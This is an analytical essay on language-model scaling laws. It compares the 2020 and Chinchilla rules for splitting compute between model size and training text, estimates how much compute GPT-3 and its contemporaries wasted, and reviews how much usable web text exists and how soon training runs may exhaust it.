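| PaLM | $2.5\times 10^{24}$ | 0.040 | 0.093 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | $5.9\times 10^{23}$ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had more compute than GPT-3, but their developers used the extra compute to reduce the size term of the loss, which was already small. The text term stayed the same or rose slightly. According to the refit, a 53-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-3's compute would have had a slightly lower loss than Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 2.7 times as much. About $5.7\times 10^{23}$ of Megatron-Turing NLG's training FLOPs were unnecessary for the loss it reached, nearly as many as were used to train Chinchilla.

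PaLM was slightly larger still, but Google trained it on about 780 billion tokens (768 billion in DeepMind's summary), which brought the factor back down to 1.7.

A model trained on 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla, but only if it were impractically large. DeepMind's unrounded constants put the text term at 0.221 for 300 billion tokens and the sum of Chinchilla's two terms at 0.227, so a model with over 100 trillion parameters could just about match it. By the refit, 2.2 trillion parameters would be enough, at 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute. The rounded constants misleadingly suggest that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large it was, because they put the text term at 0.251 and Chinchilla's total at 0.247.

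### Why the waste grows under the 2020 law

Suppose a laboratory follows the 2020 law exactly and the Chinchilla formula is true. The number of training tokens then grows with compute as $C^{0.27}$, so the text term falls as $C^{-0.27\beta}$. At large compute budgets, this term makes up nearly all of the avoidable loss.

In a well-balanced run, the compute needed to reach an avoidable loss of $R$ grows as $R^{-(\alpha+\beta)/(\alpha\beta)}$. Putting the text term in place of $R$ shows that the compute actually needed grows only as $C^{0.27(\alpha+\beta)/\alpha}$. Dividing the compute used by the compute needed gives a waste factor that grows as

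$$C^{\,1-0.27(\alpha+\beta)/\alpha}.$$

With the refitted constants, the exponent is 0.45, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the waste by about eight. The waste would stop growing only if the exponent for tokens were $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, about 0.49 in the refit.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT derived the full factor, including the size term, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They used the rounded constants and the version of the 2020 law without a correction for batch size. The last column here repeats their calculation with the refit:

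| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters under the 2020 law | Tokens | Waste factor, rounded constants | Waste factor, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $10^{21}$ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $1.3\times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| $3.14\times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 510 billion | 100 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
| $10^{25}$ | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |

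At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, well inside the range of OpenAI's 2020 experiments, following the law wastes no compute. At $10^{21}$, near the top of that range, it wastes less than half. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements of this kind look modest in small experiments, so researchers may not recognise their value before committing a lot of compute. They also suggest that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover and to exploit.

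The table also shows how much OpenAI gained by training GPT-3 on more text than its own law recommended. By the refit, GPT-3's waste factor was 1.6, compared with 5.4 for a model that followed this version of the law with the same compute budget.

### Published estimates of the gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that switching to the Chinchilla law reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and by a factor of 4 at PaLM's scale. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a factor of about 26 at PaLM's compute. The two PaLM estimates differ widely even though both groups set out to compare the same two laws.

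The likely reason is that they used different parts of the 2020 paper. Ho and colleagues minimised a loss function of model size and tokens, probably the 2020 formula for overfitting. Minimising that formula at GPT-3's budget gives roughly 170 billion parameters and 310 billion tokens, almost exactly the model OpenAI built. At PaLM's budget it gives about 560 billion parameters and 740 billion tokens, also close to the real model, and the rounded Chinchilla constants then imply a waste factor of 3.8.

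Kaplan and colleagues did not derive their law from that formula. The factor of 4 is therefore a poor estimate of the waste the published law would have caused but, apart from rounding error, a fair estimate of what laboratories wasted. This also explains why Ho and colleagues could describe GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters as close to the 2020 recommendation.

Both groups also estimated how much more efficient training had become overall. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a factor of 22,000. A factor of 4 is about 14 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply.

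Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains from individual innovations into a total of 3,360 times at $1.3\times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, relative to the LSTM, an older type of neural network. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the revised split a factor of 3.7, or about 16 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain. Changing the difference between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and Transformers by 25 per cent moves it between 485 and 35,860, which puts the revision's share between 12 and 21 per cent.

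The factor of 3.7 is also based on the assumption that laboratories followed the 2020 law, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. The assumption is wrong for GPT-3, at least. The Chinchilla revision seems to have been a large improvement by the field's standards, though much less important than the Transformer.

### From lower loss to better performance

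These factors don't measure how much more capable a better-balanced GPT-3 would have been. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the refit predicts a fall in loss of 0.026 nats, and DeepMind's constants predict a fall of 0.046. The two models tied on PIQA, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent and Gopher 29.5 when given no examples. According to an automatic classifier, the two models generated about equally toxic text. Better training methods also account for some of the improvement, so a fall in loss can't be reliably converted into a gain in test scores.

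A narrower problem is that the constants come from one collection of text and one laboratory's tokeniser. Gundlach and colleagues list fits to other collections in which $E$ ranges from 1.68 to 2.01. Researchers estimate $E$ together with the other constants, so a different $E$ usually comes with a different text term, as in the two fits for GPT-3.

Measured losses can also differ from the predictions. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the gap in loss is 0.08 nats, larger than either fit predicts. Wikipedia is an unusual sample of text, and leakage of test text into the training data may have helped Chinchilla. But OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text from DeepMind's, and the factors of 1.6 and 2.4 are only what DeepMind's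 experiments imply for a model of GPT-3's shape.

The formula may also understate the waste in the most unbalanced models. *Chinchilla Scaling* left out five outlying runs, some of which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute. The researchers could not explain why. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 0.5 tokens per parameter, had only slightly more text for its size than those runs, so its factor of 2.9 is less reliable than GPT-3's 1.6.

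### Whether the gain was an overhang

In discussions of AI progress, an *overhang* is a gain that a laboratory could make at once with the hardware it already has. The revised split largely fits that description, because it needed no new chips or type of model and DeepMind obtained the gain on its first large attempt. However, the laboratory still needed enough extra text, and it had to pay for a full training run because the revision did not improve existing models.

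The size of the overhang depends on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the compute GPT-3 wasted equaled four to eight months of growth, and Megatron-Turing NLG's equaled nine to fourteen. About 22 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the Chinchilla paper, and on the same trend compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time. Laboratories that kept the old split between model size and training text could therefore still make rapid progress by using more compute, which may have made the mistake easier to tolerate.

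A laboratory could also make this gain only once, since a developer who already uses the Chinchilla split gains nothing further from it. The calculated advantage over the 2020 law still grows with compute, reaching a factor of 17 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs according to the refit. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that efficiency can appear to grow exponentially when it is measured against an old enough method, even if the methods in current use stay the same.

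The overhang was also absent at first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a simple model in which capabilities are $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms do not raise capabilities until compute catches up.

The revised split behaved somewhat like this deliberately extreme case. Compared with the 2020 law, it would have saved a laboratory with $10^{19}$ FLOPs almost no compute. At the budget of Megatron-Turing NLG, it would have saved about two thirds of the compute that Microsoft and Nvidia used.

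## What laboratories had collected and what they trained on

A better-balanced model trained with GPT-3's compute would have needed about a trillion tokens, so OpenAI could have trained one only if it had that much text. Papers on the large models of 2020 to 2022 often report both how many tokens a model was trained on and how much text had been collected, so readers can check which laboratories had enough.

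In this table, the numbers of tokens processed come from a list by Hoffmann and colleagues, except for GLaM's. The last column applies the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to the compute of each run:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Tokens collected | Best number of tokens for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 499 billion | 1.0 trillion |
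| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | not given | 1.0 trillion |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 2.81 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.35 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 339 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion (96.6 billion active) | about 600 billion | 6.2 per active parameter | 1.6 trillion | – |

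LaMDA and GLaM are Google models. GLaM is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which half of the layers each contain 64 alternative blocks, and a token passes through only two of the blocks in each such layer. Only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through, add to the computation needed to process it. The Chinchilla law describes ordinary models, so the table gives no optimum for GLaM.

DeepMind and Google had collected more text than Gopher and LaMDA would have needed with the better split, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had collected far less than their models would have needed.

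### Collections sized to fit the run

Brown and colleagues list the sources of GPT-3's training text. The last column here follows from the sizes and epochs they give:

| Source | Share of the training mixture | Epochs | Tokens collected | Tokens never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion | about 230 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion | about 31 billion |
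| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion | none |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion | none |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion | none |

Because of the repeats, the 300 billion tokens contained only about 240 billion different ones. About 260 billion tokens, most of them from Common Crawl, went unused. They would have filled about a third of GPT-3's data headroom of 750 billion tokens. To fill the rest, OpenAI would have had to repeat text, filter Common Crawl less strictly or collect more, all of which were feasible. Two passes through the whole collection would have come to a trillion tokens, although a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

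Microsoft and Nvidia had even less text to spare. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022), they started with the best parts of the Pile and added two news and story collections. They then processed two snapshots of Common Crawl, aiming for about 150 billion tokens.

A classifier scored each page by its resemblance to text from trusted sources. The filter removed about 80 per cent of the text, which was less strict than some earlier teams' filters. Smith and colleagues judged the results acceptable after reading samples, and noted that the setting let them slightly exceed their token goal. The two snapshots yielded 151 billion tokens.

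Laboratories collected as much text as their planned training runs required. OpenAI had used 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl for GPT-3, while Microsoft and Nvidia stopped after two because they had enough text. Further snapshots would have repeated much of what they already had, since only 53 per cent of the documents in one of the two and 34 per cent in the other came from addresses missing from earlier snapshots. But a laboratory that wanted 1.7 trillion tokens could have tried to collect them from more snapshots.

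### Collections much larger than the run

DeepMind's case is the clearest, because it trained Gopher and Chinchilla on the same collection. In *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) date MassiveText to November 2020 and give the number of tokens in each part, which add up to 2.35 trillion. Gopher's run was 12.8 per cent as long. The third column here follows from the proportions in which they sampled the parts:

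| Part of MassiveText | Tokens | Epochs for Gopher | Epochs for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| Books | 560 billion | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 billion | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| News | 676 billion | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GitHub (code) | 422 billion | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 1.5 | 3.40 |

Gopher's training left about 2.05 trillion tokens of MassiveText unused, well over the model's headroom of 1.2 trillion. DeepMind had already filtered and deduplicated this text, so it could train Chinchilla without collecting more. Of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, nearly 1.3 trillion were unique and the rest were repeats. The unique tokens made up a little over half of MassiveText.

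The total still overstates how much useful text DeepMind had in reserve. News and code made up almost half of MassiveText, but Rae and colleagues gave them only 13 per cent of Gopher's training mixture because they tuned the proportions for performance on downstream tasks. MassiveWeb supplied 48 per cent of the mixture, so a run would use up MassiveWeb after 1.05 trillion tokens in total and then have to repeat it. DeepMind accepted some repetition for Chinchilla.

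Google had a still larger collection. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialogue model with a training set of 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, drawn from public conversations and web pages. Hoffmann and colleagues list only 168 billion tokens for LaMDA's training run, 6 per cent of the tokens in that set.

The figure of 168 billion tokens is hard to reconcile with the hardware use that Thoppilan and colleagues report. They used 1,024 chips for about 57.7 days, at 56.5 per cent utilisation and a quoted speed of 123 trillion operations a second. If that speed is the chip's peak, the run took about $3.5\times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. By the $6ND$ shortcut, a model with 137 billion parameters could process about 430 billion tokens with that much compute. Some of the operations may have been calculations repeated to save memory, which would lower the estimate.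 Even at 430 billion tokens, LaMDA would have processed only 15 per cent as many tokens as its collection held. The best number of tokens for this larger amount of compute would have been about 1.1 trillion, less than half of what Google had collected.

In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained on 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, from a dataset of 1.6 trillion. Based on the mixture weights, the run went through Wikipedia about 12 times and the filtered web pages 1.8 times, but processed less than 2 per cent of the news. They repeated the text they valued most while hundreds of billions of other tokens went unused.

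Du and colleagues had also discarded most of their web text, keeping 143 billion tokens out of about 7 trillion, or about 2 per cent. To test the filtering, they trained a smaller model twice with the same settings and mixture, once with the filtered pages and once with the unfiltered ones. The filtered version did consistently better, especially on tasks that involve writing text. The experiment shows that a laboratory can't treat raw web text as equivalent to the same number of tokens of filtered text. It doesn't show where the best threshold lies, and a laboratory short of text might well keep more than 2 per cent.

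### Why so many runs stopped near 300 billion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the convention to the 2020 scaling law and the example of GPT-3. Several of them had also worked on Gopher, so they had nearly first-hand knowledge of DeepMind's own choice. The Gopher paper's description of training gives the figure of 300 billion tokens but no reason for it.

In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) at AI21 Labs report that they tried in part to reproduce the structure of GPT-3's training data and adopted its batch sizes and learning rates. But they used 76 layers instead of GPT-3's 96, based on a theory about the best depth for a given number of parameters, and built a tokeniser with a vocabulary five times as large.

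Jurassic-1's new tokeniser makes it look more likely that Lieber and colleagues copied GPT-3's figure of 300 billion tokens and did not set out to train on more text. It encodes some whole phrases as single tokens, so it splits the same English text into 28 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-3's tokeniser does. Jurassic-1's 300 billion tokens therefore held about as much text as 420 billion of GPT-3's, and about 215 billion would have matched the text in GPT-3's run.

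Smith and colleagues likewise built on GPT-3's methods for collecting data and estimated their learning rate from its published settings. They said they were continuing the trend towards larger models because earlier increases in size had brought impressive improvements. They planned for the learning rate to decay over 340 billion tokens, about the size of their collection, but trained on 270 billion. The schedule was 26 per cent longer than the run, just past the 25 per cent limit that Hoffmann and colleagues later found.

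The 2020 law can't by itself explain why the number of training tokens stayed the same. Scaling up from GPT-3 with the law's exponent of 0.27 gives about 340 billion tokens for Gopher's compute and about 390 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG's, but both laboratories used less. They most likely took the number from GPT-3, and the law gave them little reason to change it.

A fixed length also made it easier to compare models of different sizes. Brown and colleagues, who wanted to test whether loss fell smoothly with size when there was enough text, used the same length for all their main models. Rae and colleagues did the same with six models, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters. This is a sensible design for studying size, but it produced very different ratios of text to parameters:

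| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter after 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gopher-family model | 44 million | 6,800 |
| Smallest main GPT-3 model | 125 million | 2,400 |
| Second-largest Gopher-family model | 7.1 billion | 42 |
| Second-largest GPT-3 model | 13 billion | 23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 |

By the Chinchilla ratio, 300 billion tokens is the right amount for a 15-billion-parameter model, so OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model was close to compute-optimal, apparently by accident. Only the largest models were trained on too little text, and they were also the most expensive to retrain with a different number of tokens.

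### What the unused text shows about recognition

DeepMind and Google already had the text on disk, filtered and ready for use. Du and colleagues saw no need to worry about overfitting, so they turned off dropout, a technique that reduces it by randomly disabling parts of a model during training. They explained that the available tokens were "much greater than the number of processed tokens". (This wording is in the version published in 2022, after the Chinchilla study.) They didn't present the surplus as a reason to train a smaller model for longer.

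A laboratory may collect more text than it will use so that it can freely choose the proportions of books, news and web pages and avoid repeating most of them. DeepMind's collection of 2.35 trillion tokens therefore doesn't show that it expected to benefit from training on all of them.

The decision to train Gopher on 300 billion tokens is better evidence. DeepMind had the text and the compute for a model like Chinchilla, which would also have been cheaper to run. If the people who planned Gopher had known how much better such a model would be, they would probably have built it instead. They may have had some doubts about the 2020 law, but not enough to risk an expensive run on a different split.

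This evidence doesn't show when DeepMind changed its view. Training over 400 models takes time, so some of its researchers must have had the main result before they published it in March 2022. The Gopher paper appeared in December 2021, but it describes an earlier decision and may not reflect what everyone at the laboratory believed by then.

The smaller collections are harder to interpret. Microsoft and Nvidia gathered 339 billion tokens because they planned a run of roughly that length, so the size of their collection is weak evidence of how much text they thought they could get. They do seem to have seen little value in having more. AI21's account of training Jurassic-1 gives no collection size to compare with the length of the run.

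### Longer runs and smaller models

Google's PaLM, trained on 780 billion tokens, was an early departure from the convention. Google published its results in April 2022, too soon after the Chinchilla study for the run to have been a response to it. PaLM still used far fewer than the 3 trillion tokens that DeepMind recommended for that amount of compute. Google had collected nearly that many for LaMDA.

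The largest of the LLaMA models that Meta released in February 2023 was close to the Chinchilla ratio. It had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text, or about 22 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest, with about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or nearly 150 per parameter. AI21 also gathered more text for Jurassic-2, the successor to Jurassic-1. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), a transparency report, lists a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, though training may have used more or fewer.

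Later developers have trained small models much further past the optimum. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 tokens per parameter. With the same training compute and the Chinchilla ratio, a developer would train a model of 25 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The larger model would have a lower loss, but it would need more than six times as much compute to process each token after training.

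Developers accept the higher loss, or the extra training needed to avoid it, because they pay for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it. Adding the cost of use to the cost of training shows where the balance lies. If users put $U$ tokens through a model over its lifetime, the total compute is about

$$6ND + 2NU.$$

Suppose the developer wants to reach a certain loss as cheaply as possible. Let $x$ be the size term of the Chinchilla formula and $y$ the text term, as in the calculation for GPT-3 above. The lowest total then satisfies

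$$\alpha x = \beta y\left(1+\frac{U}{3D}\right).$$

When nobody uses the model, $U$ is zero and this becomes the ordinary condition for a compute-optimal run. As $U$ increases, the size term should grow relative to the text term, so the developer should train a smaller model on more text.

The following table uses the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* to find models with the same predicted loss as GPT-3, and assumes that users put 5 trillion tokens through each of them. Compute is in units of $10^{23}$ FLOPs:

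| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 billion | 2.1 trillion | 103 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 15 billion | 3.8 trillion | 255 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 15.8 trillion | 1,580 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

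The 41-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train. The 20-billion-parameter model takes 29 per cent more to train but has the lowest total compute, about 26 per cent less than the larger model. Below 20 billion parameters, the extra training soon takes more compute than it saves. A model with fewer than about 6 billion parameters could never reach this loss, however much text it processed, because its size term alone would be too large.

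These numbers are rough. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula worked poorly for models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, so the last two rows are the least reliable. The calculation also counts an operation in use the same as one in training, though laboratories may use their chips less efficiently when they serve users. A developer also has to guess $U$ before training begins. With 2 trillion tokens of use instead of 5 trillion, the 20-billion-parameter model would save only about 8 per cent compared with the 41-billion-parameter one.

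Running costs also change how much text a laboratory wants. In this example, the developer needs 2.1 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3 at the lowest total cost, about four times as many as OpenAI had collected for it.

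## How much text existed and how long the reserve would last

DeepMind's MassiveText alone held more than twice the one trillion tokens that suited GPT-3's compute budget. But a one-trillion-parameter model needs about 21 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla law, and no collection from 2020 to 2022 came close to that after filtering.

Estimates of the *text stock*, all the text that someone could in principle collect for training, range from a few trillion tokens to tens of thousands of trillions, mostly because they count different kinds of text. There are far more raw web pages than pages worth training on, and private messages may contain more text than the public web.

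### The 2022 estimate

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the first version of *Will we run out of data?* in late 2022, a few months after the Chinchilla study. They estimated the stocks of all text and high-quality text separately, because developers usually trained on the latter.

They estimated the total amount of text by combining five models, based on factors such as the number of internet users, the output of popular platforms and the size of Common Crawl. The result was between $7\times 10^{13}$ and $7\times 10^{16}$ words, or about 90 trillion to 90,000 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token, the ratio they adopted later. The top of the range comes from two highly theoretical models that they trusted least. They thought a rich company such as Google could very likely get about $10^{14}$ words, or 125 trillion tokens.

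"Will We Run Out of Data?" defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or the votes of forum users. To estimate how much existed, the paper examined the contents of the Pile, MassiveText and PaLM's training set. It then estimated the supply of digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a larger high-quality collection. The resulting estimate was 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The central figure is about 11 trillion tokens, enough to train a compute-optimal model of roughly 560 billion parameters.

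Villalobos and colleagues expected datasets to exhaust the stock of high-quality text in 2024 if they kept growing as before. They expected low-quality text to last until about 2032 on the same trend, or 2040 if compute limited the growth of datasets.

### Why the 2024 estimate was higher

For the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, the researchers started from the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, asked Google how many pages contained each, and worked out how large the index must be to produce those counts. The median answer was 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

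$$250\times 10^{9} \times \frac{7{,}000}{4} \approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}.$$

They simulated the whole range of each input, so their published median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The same arithmetic for Common Crawl's 75 billion distinct addresses gives their figure of 130 trillion. They estimated 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

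These are raw totals. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, for example, is about 100 trillion. They multiplied the usable text by up to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The summary of *Will we run out of data?* on Epoch AI's website puts this *effective stock* at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, while the paper itself gives about 400 trillion.

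The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens in comparable terms. The researchers attribute the increase to two findings from 2023. Carefully filtered web text was at least as good for training as books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and repeating text did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. They had listed better filtering of low-quality sources as one reason their 2022 forecast might be wrong.

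That forecast was fairly accurate about demand. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so training sets outgrew the estimated stock of high-quality text roughly when predicted. Developers could continue because the actual stock was larger than estimated.

### A check from text that people extracted

The accuracy of estimates based on page counts depends on their assumptions about filtering. Several teams have since filtered most of Common Crawl, and the sizes of their datasets are a useful check.

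In 2023 the largest public English datasets held about 350 billion tokens each. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, set out to build one of 3 to 6 trillion, citing the Chinchilla law as the reason for that size. They extracted the main text from each page, discarded non-English text, filtered out spam and repetition with simple rules, many of them from the Gopher paper, and then removed duplicates. These steps eliminated nearly 90 per cent of the documents and left 5 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text alone outperformed public models trained on the Pile and, at equal compute, matched the GPT-3 models on the tests the team used.

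Developers soon began using this reserve of text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a training mixture of 3.5 trillion tokens, 84 per cent of it from the web. The total is close to the optimal amount for a model of GPT-3's size under the Chinchilla law.

Guilherme Penedo also led a larger effort at the company Hugging Face, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The team processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and basic filtering left 36 trillion English tokens. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the result did little better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave a much better model. Further filtering left 15 trillion in the published dataset, which has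 since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include repeated text, because a page that stayed online for years can appear in many snapshots and each copy is counted. Under a strict test for duplicates, there may be only 4 trillion tokens of distinct English text, close to RefinedWeb's 5 trillion. That figure depends on the test, which counted documents as duplicates if they were about 75 per cent similar.

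An independent blog made its own estimate. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) suggests that English might yield 40 to 90 trillion tokens with more web text and sources that are harder to obtain. The last column below divides each total by 20 tokens per parameter:

| Stock or dataset | Tokens | Largest compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (English web) | 5 trillion | 250 billion parameters |
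| High-quality text, 2022 estimate | 11 trillion | 560 billion |
| FineWeb in 2024 (English web, with repeats) | 15 trillion | 750 billion |
| English text, Educating Silicon | 40–90 trillion | 2–4.5 trillion |
| Usable part of the indexed web, 2024 estimate | about 100 trillion | 5 trillion |

The 21 trillion tokens for a one-trillion-parameter model are therefore slightly more than people have published from the English web, but well within the estimates of what exists. A little under half of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so a developer could perhaps double the figures in the first and third rows by including other languages.

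### What was already online in 2020

RefinedWeb and FineWeb include pages written after GPT-3, so their sizes don't directly show how much text existed in 2020. The web's growth rate is also uncertain. Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, perhaps because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year. In 2022 they had estimated faster growth for Common Crawl, at nearly 17 per cent.

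Even at the highest of these rates, a lot of text already existed in 2020. Shrinking FineWeb's 4 trillion distinct tokens by 17 per cent a year for four years leaves about 2.2 trillion, and shrinking RefinedWeb's 5 trillion for three years leaves 3.1 trillion. The calculation is crude because the crawler may have found a page long after someone wrote it. But it suggests that the English web alone could have supplied GPT-3's trillion tokens two or three times over, without any books or code.

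Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl snapshot from late 2013 and found about 31 billion tokens that did not recur in later snapshots and, after deduplication, another 171 billion that did. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* applied similar steps to one snapshot and also got about 200 billion tokens. The 2013 snapshot, taken seven years before GPT-3, thus held about two thirds as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

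OpenAI kept 410 billion tokens from 41 snapshots. FineWeb averages 156 billion tokens per snapshot, which would come to 6.4 trillion for 41. Part of the gap arises because the larger figure counts many pages more than once, and the rest comes from OpenAI's stricter filtering.

It would be unfair to judge OpenAI's filter by what later teams learned. The FineWeb team trained over 70 models to find out which filters help, using about 80,000 hours on chips that didn't exist in 2020. Before RefinedWeb, researchers generally considered even well-processed web text worse than curated sources, and Google's experiment with GLaM seemed to support strict filtering. A laboratory that wanted trillions of tokens in 2020 could have found the pages but would have had to guess how many were good enough. MassiveText is better evidence of what was possible at the time, because DeepMind collected and filtered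 it then.

There was not nearly enough compute to exhaust the supply. A compute-optimal run on 5 trillion tokens takes $7.5\times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, 24 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

### More unused text and a faster-growing demand

The Chinchilla revision showed that it was worth training on hundreds of billions of tokens that laboratories had ignored. But it also showed that future models would need far more text than laboratories had planned for, so the supply would run out much sooner.

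The second effect is easy to underestimate. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of training compute at a factor of 4 a year and the growth of web text at 3 per cent. If compute quadruples, the 2020 law calls for 1.45 times as many tokens and the Chinchilla law for twice as many. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and ignoring the slow growth of the web, demand would pass two of the totals above after these intervals:

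| Allocation | Tokens at GPT-3's budget | Growth in tokens per year | Years to reach 5 trillion | Years to reach 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's run, then the 2020 law | 0.3 trillion | 1.45 times | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Chinchilla law | 1.0 trillion | 2 times | 2.3 | 6.6 |

Under the 2020 law, 100 trillion usable tokens would last until late 2035, but under the Chinchilla law they would run out around the end of 2026. Part of the difference comes from the larger amount of training text needed at the start, and the rest comes from faster growth in that amount, which matters more the longer the projection runs.

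A footnote in the 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?* mistakenly gives the 2020 recommendation as a fivefold increase in the dataset for each tenfold increase in compute. The recommendation was to increase model size fivefold and only double the dataset. If the footnote were correct, the Chinchilla revision would have slowed the growth in demand for text. The error doesn't affect the paper's forecast, which used the Chinchilla law.

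Worry about scarcity followed within months of the revision. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that high-quality text would run out with a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* that text on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year and training sets by 200 per cent. (The paper that he and his colleagues published two months later has training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, which is an increase of 140 per cent.)

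*Will we run out of data?* forecasts that a single training run, using about $5\times 10^{28}$ FLOPs, will use the entire effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date moves earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to save on running costs. Its summary gives 2027 for models trained with five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and 2025 for 100 times that ratio. The forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't easily tell how close the largest runs are to the limit. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, for example, did not publish the sizes of their training sets.

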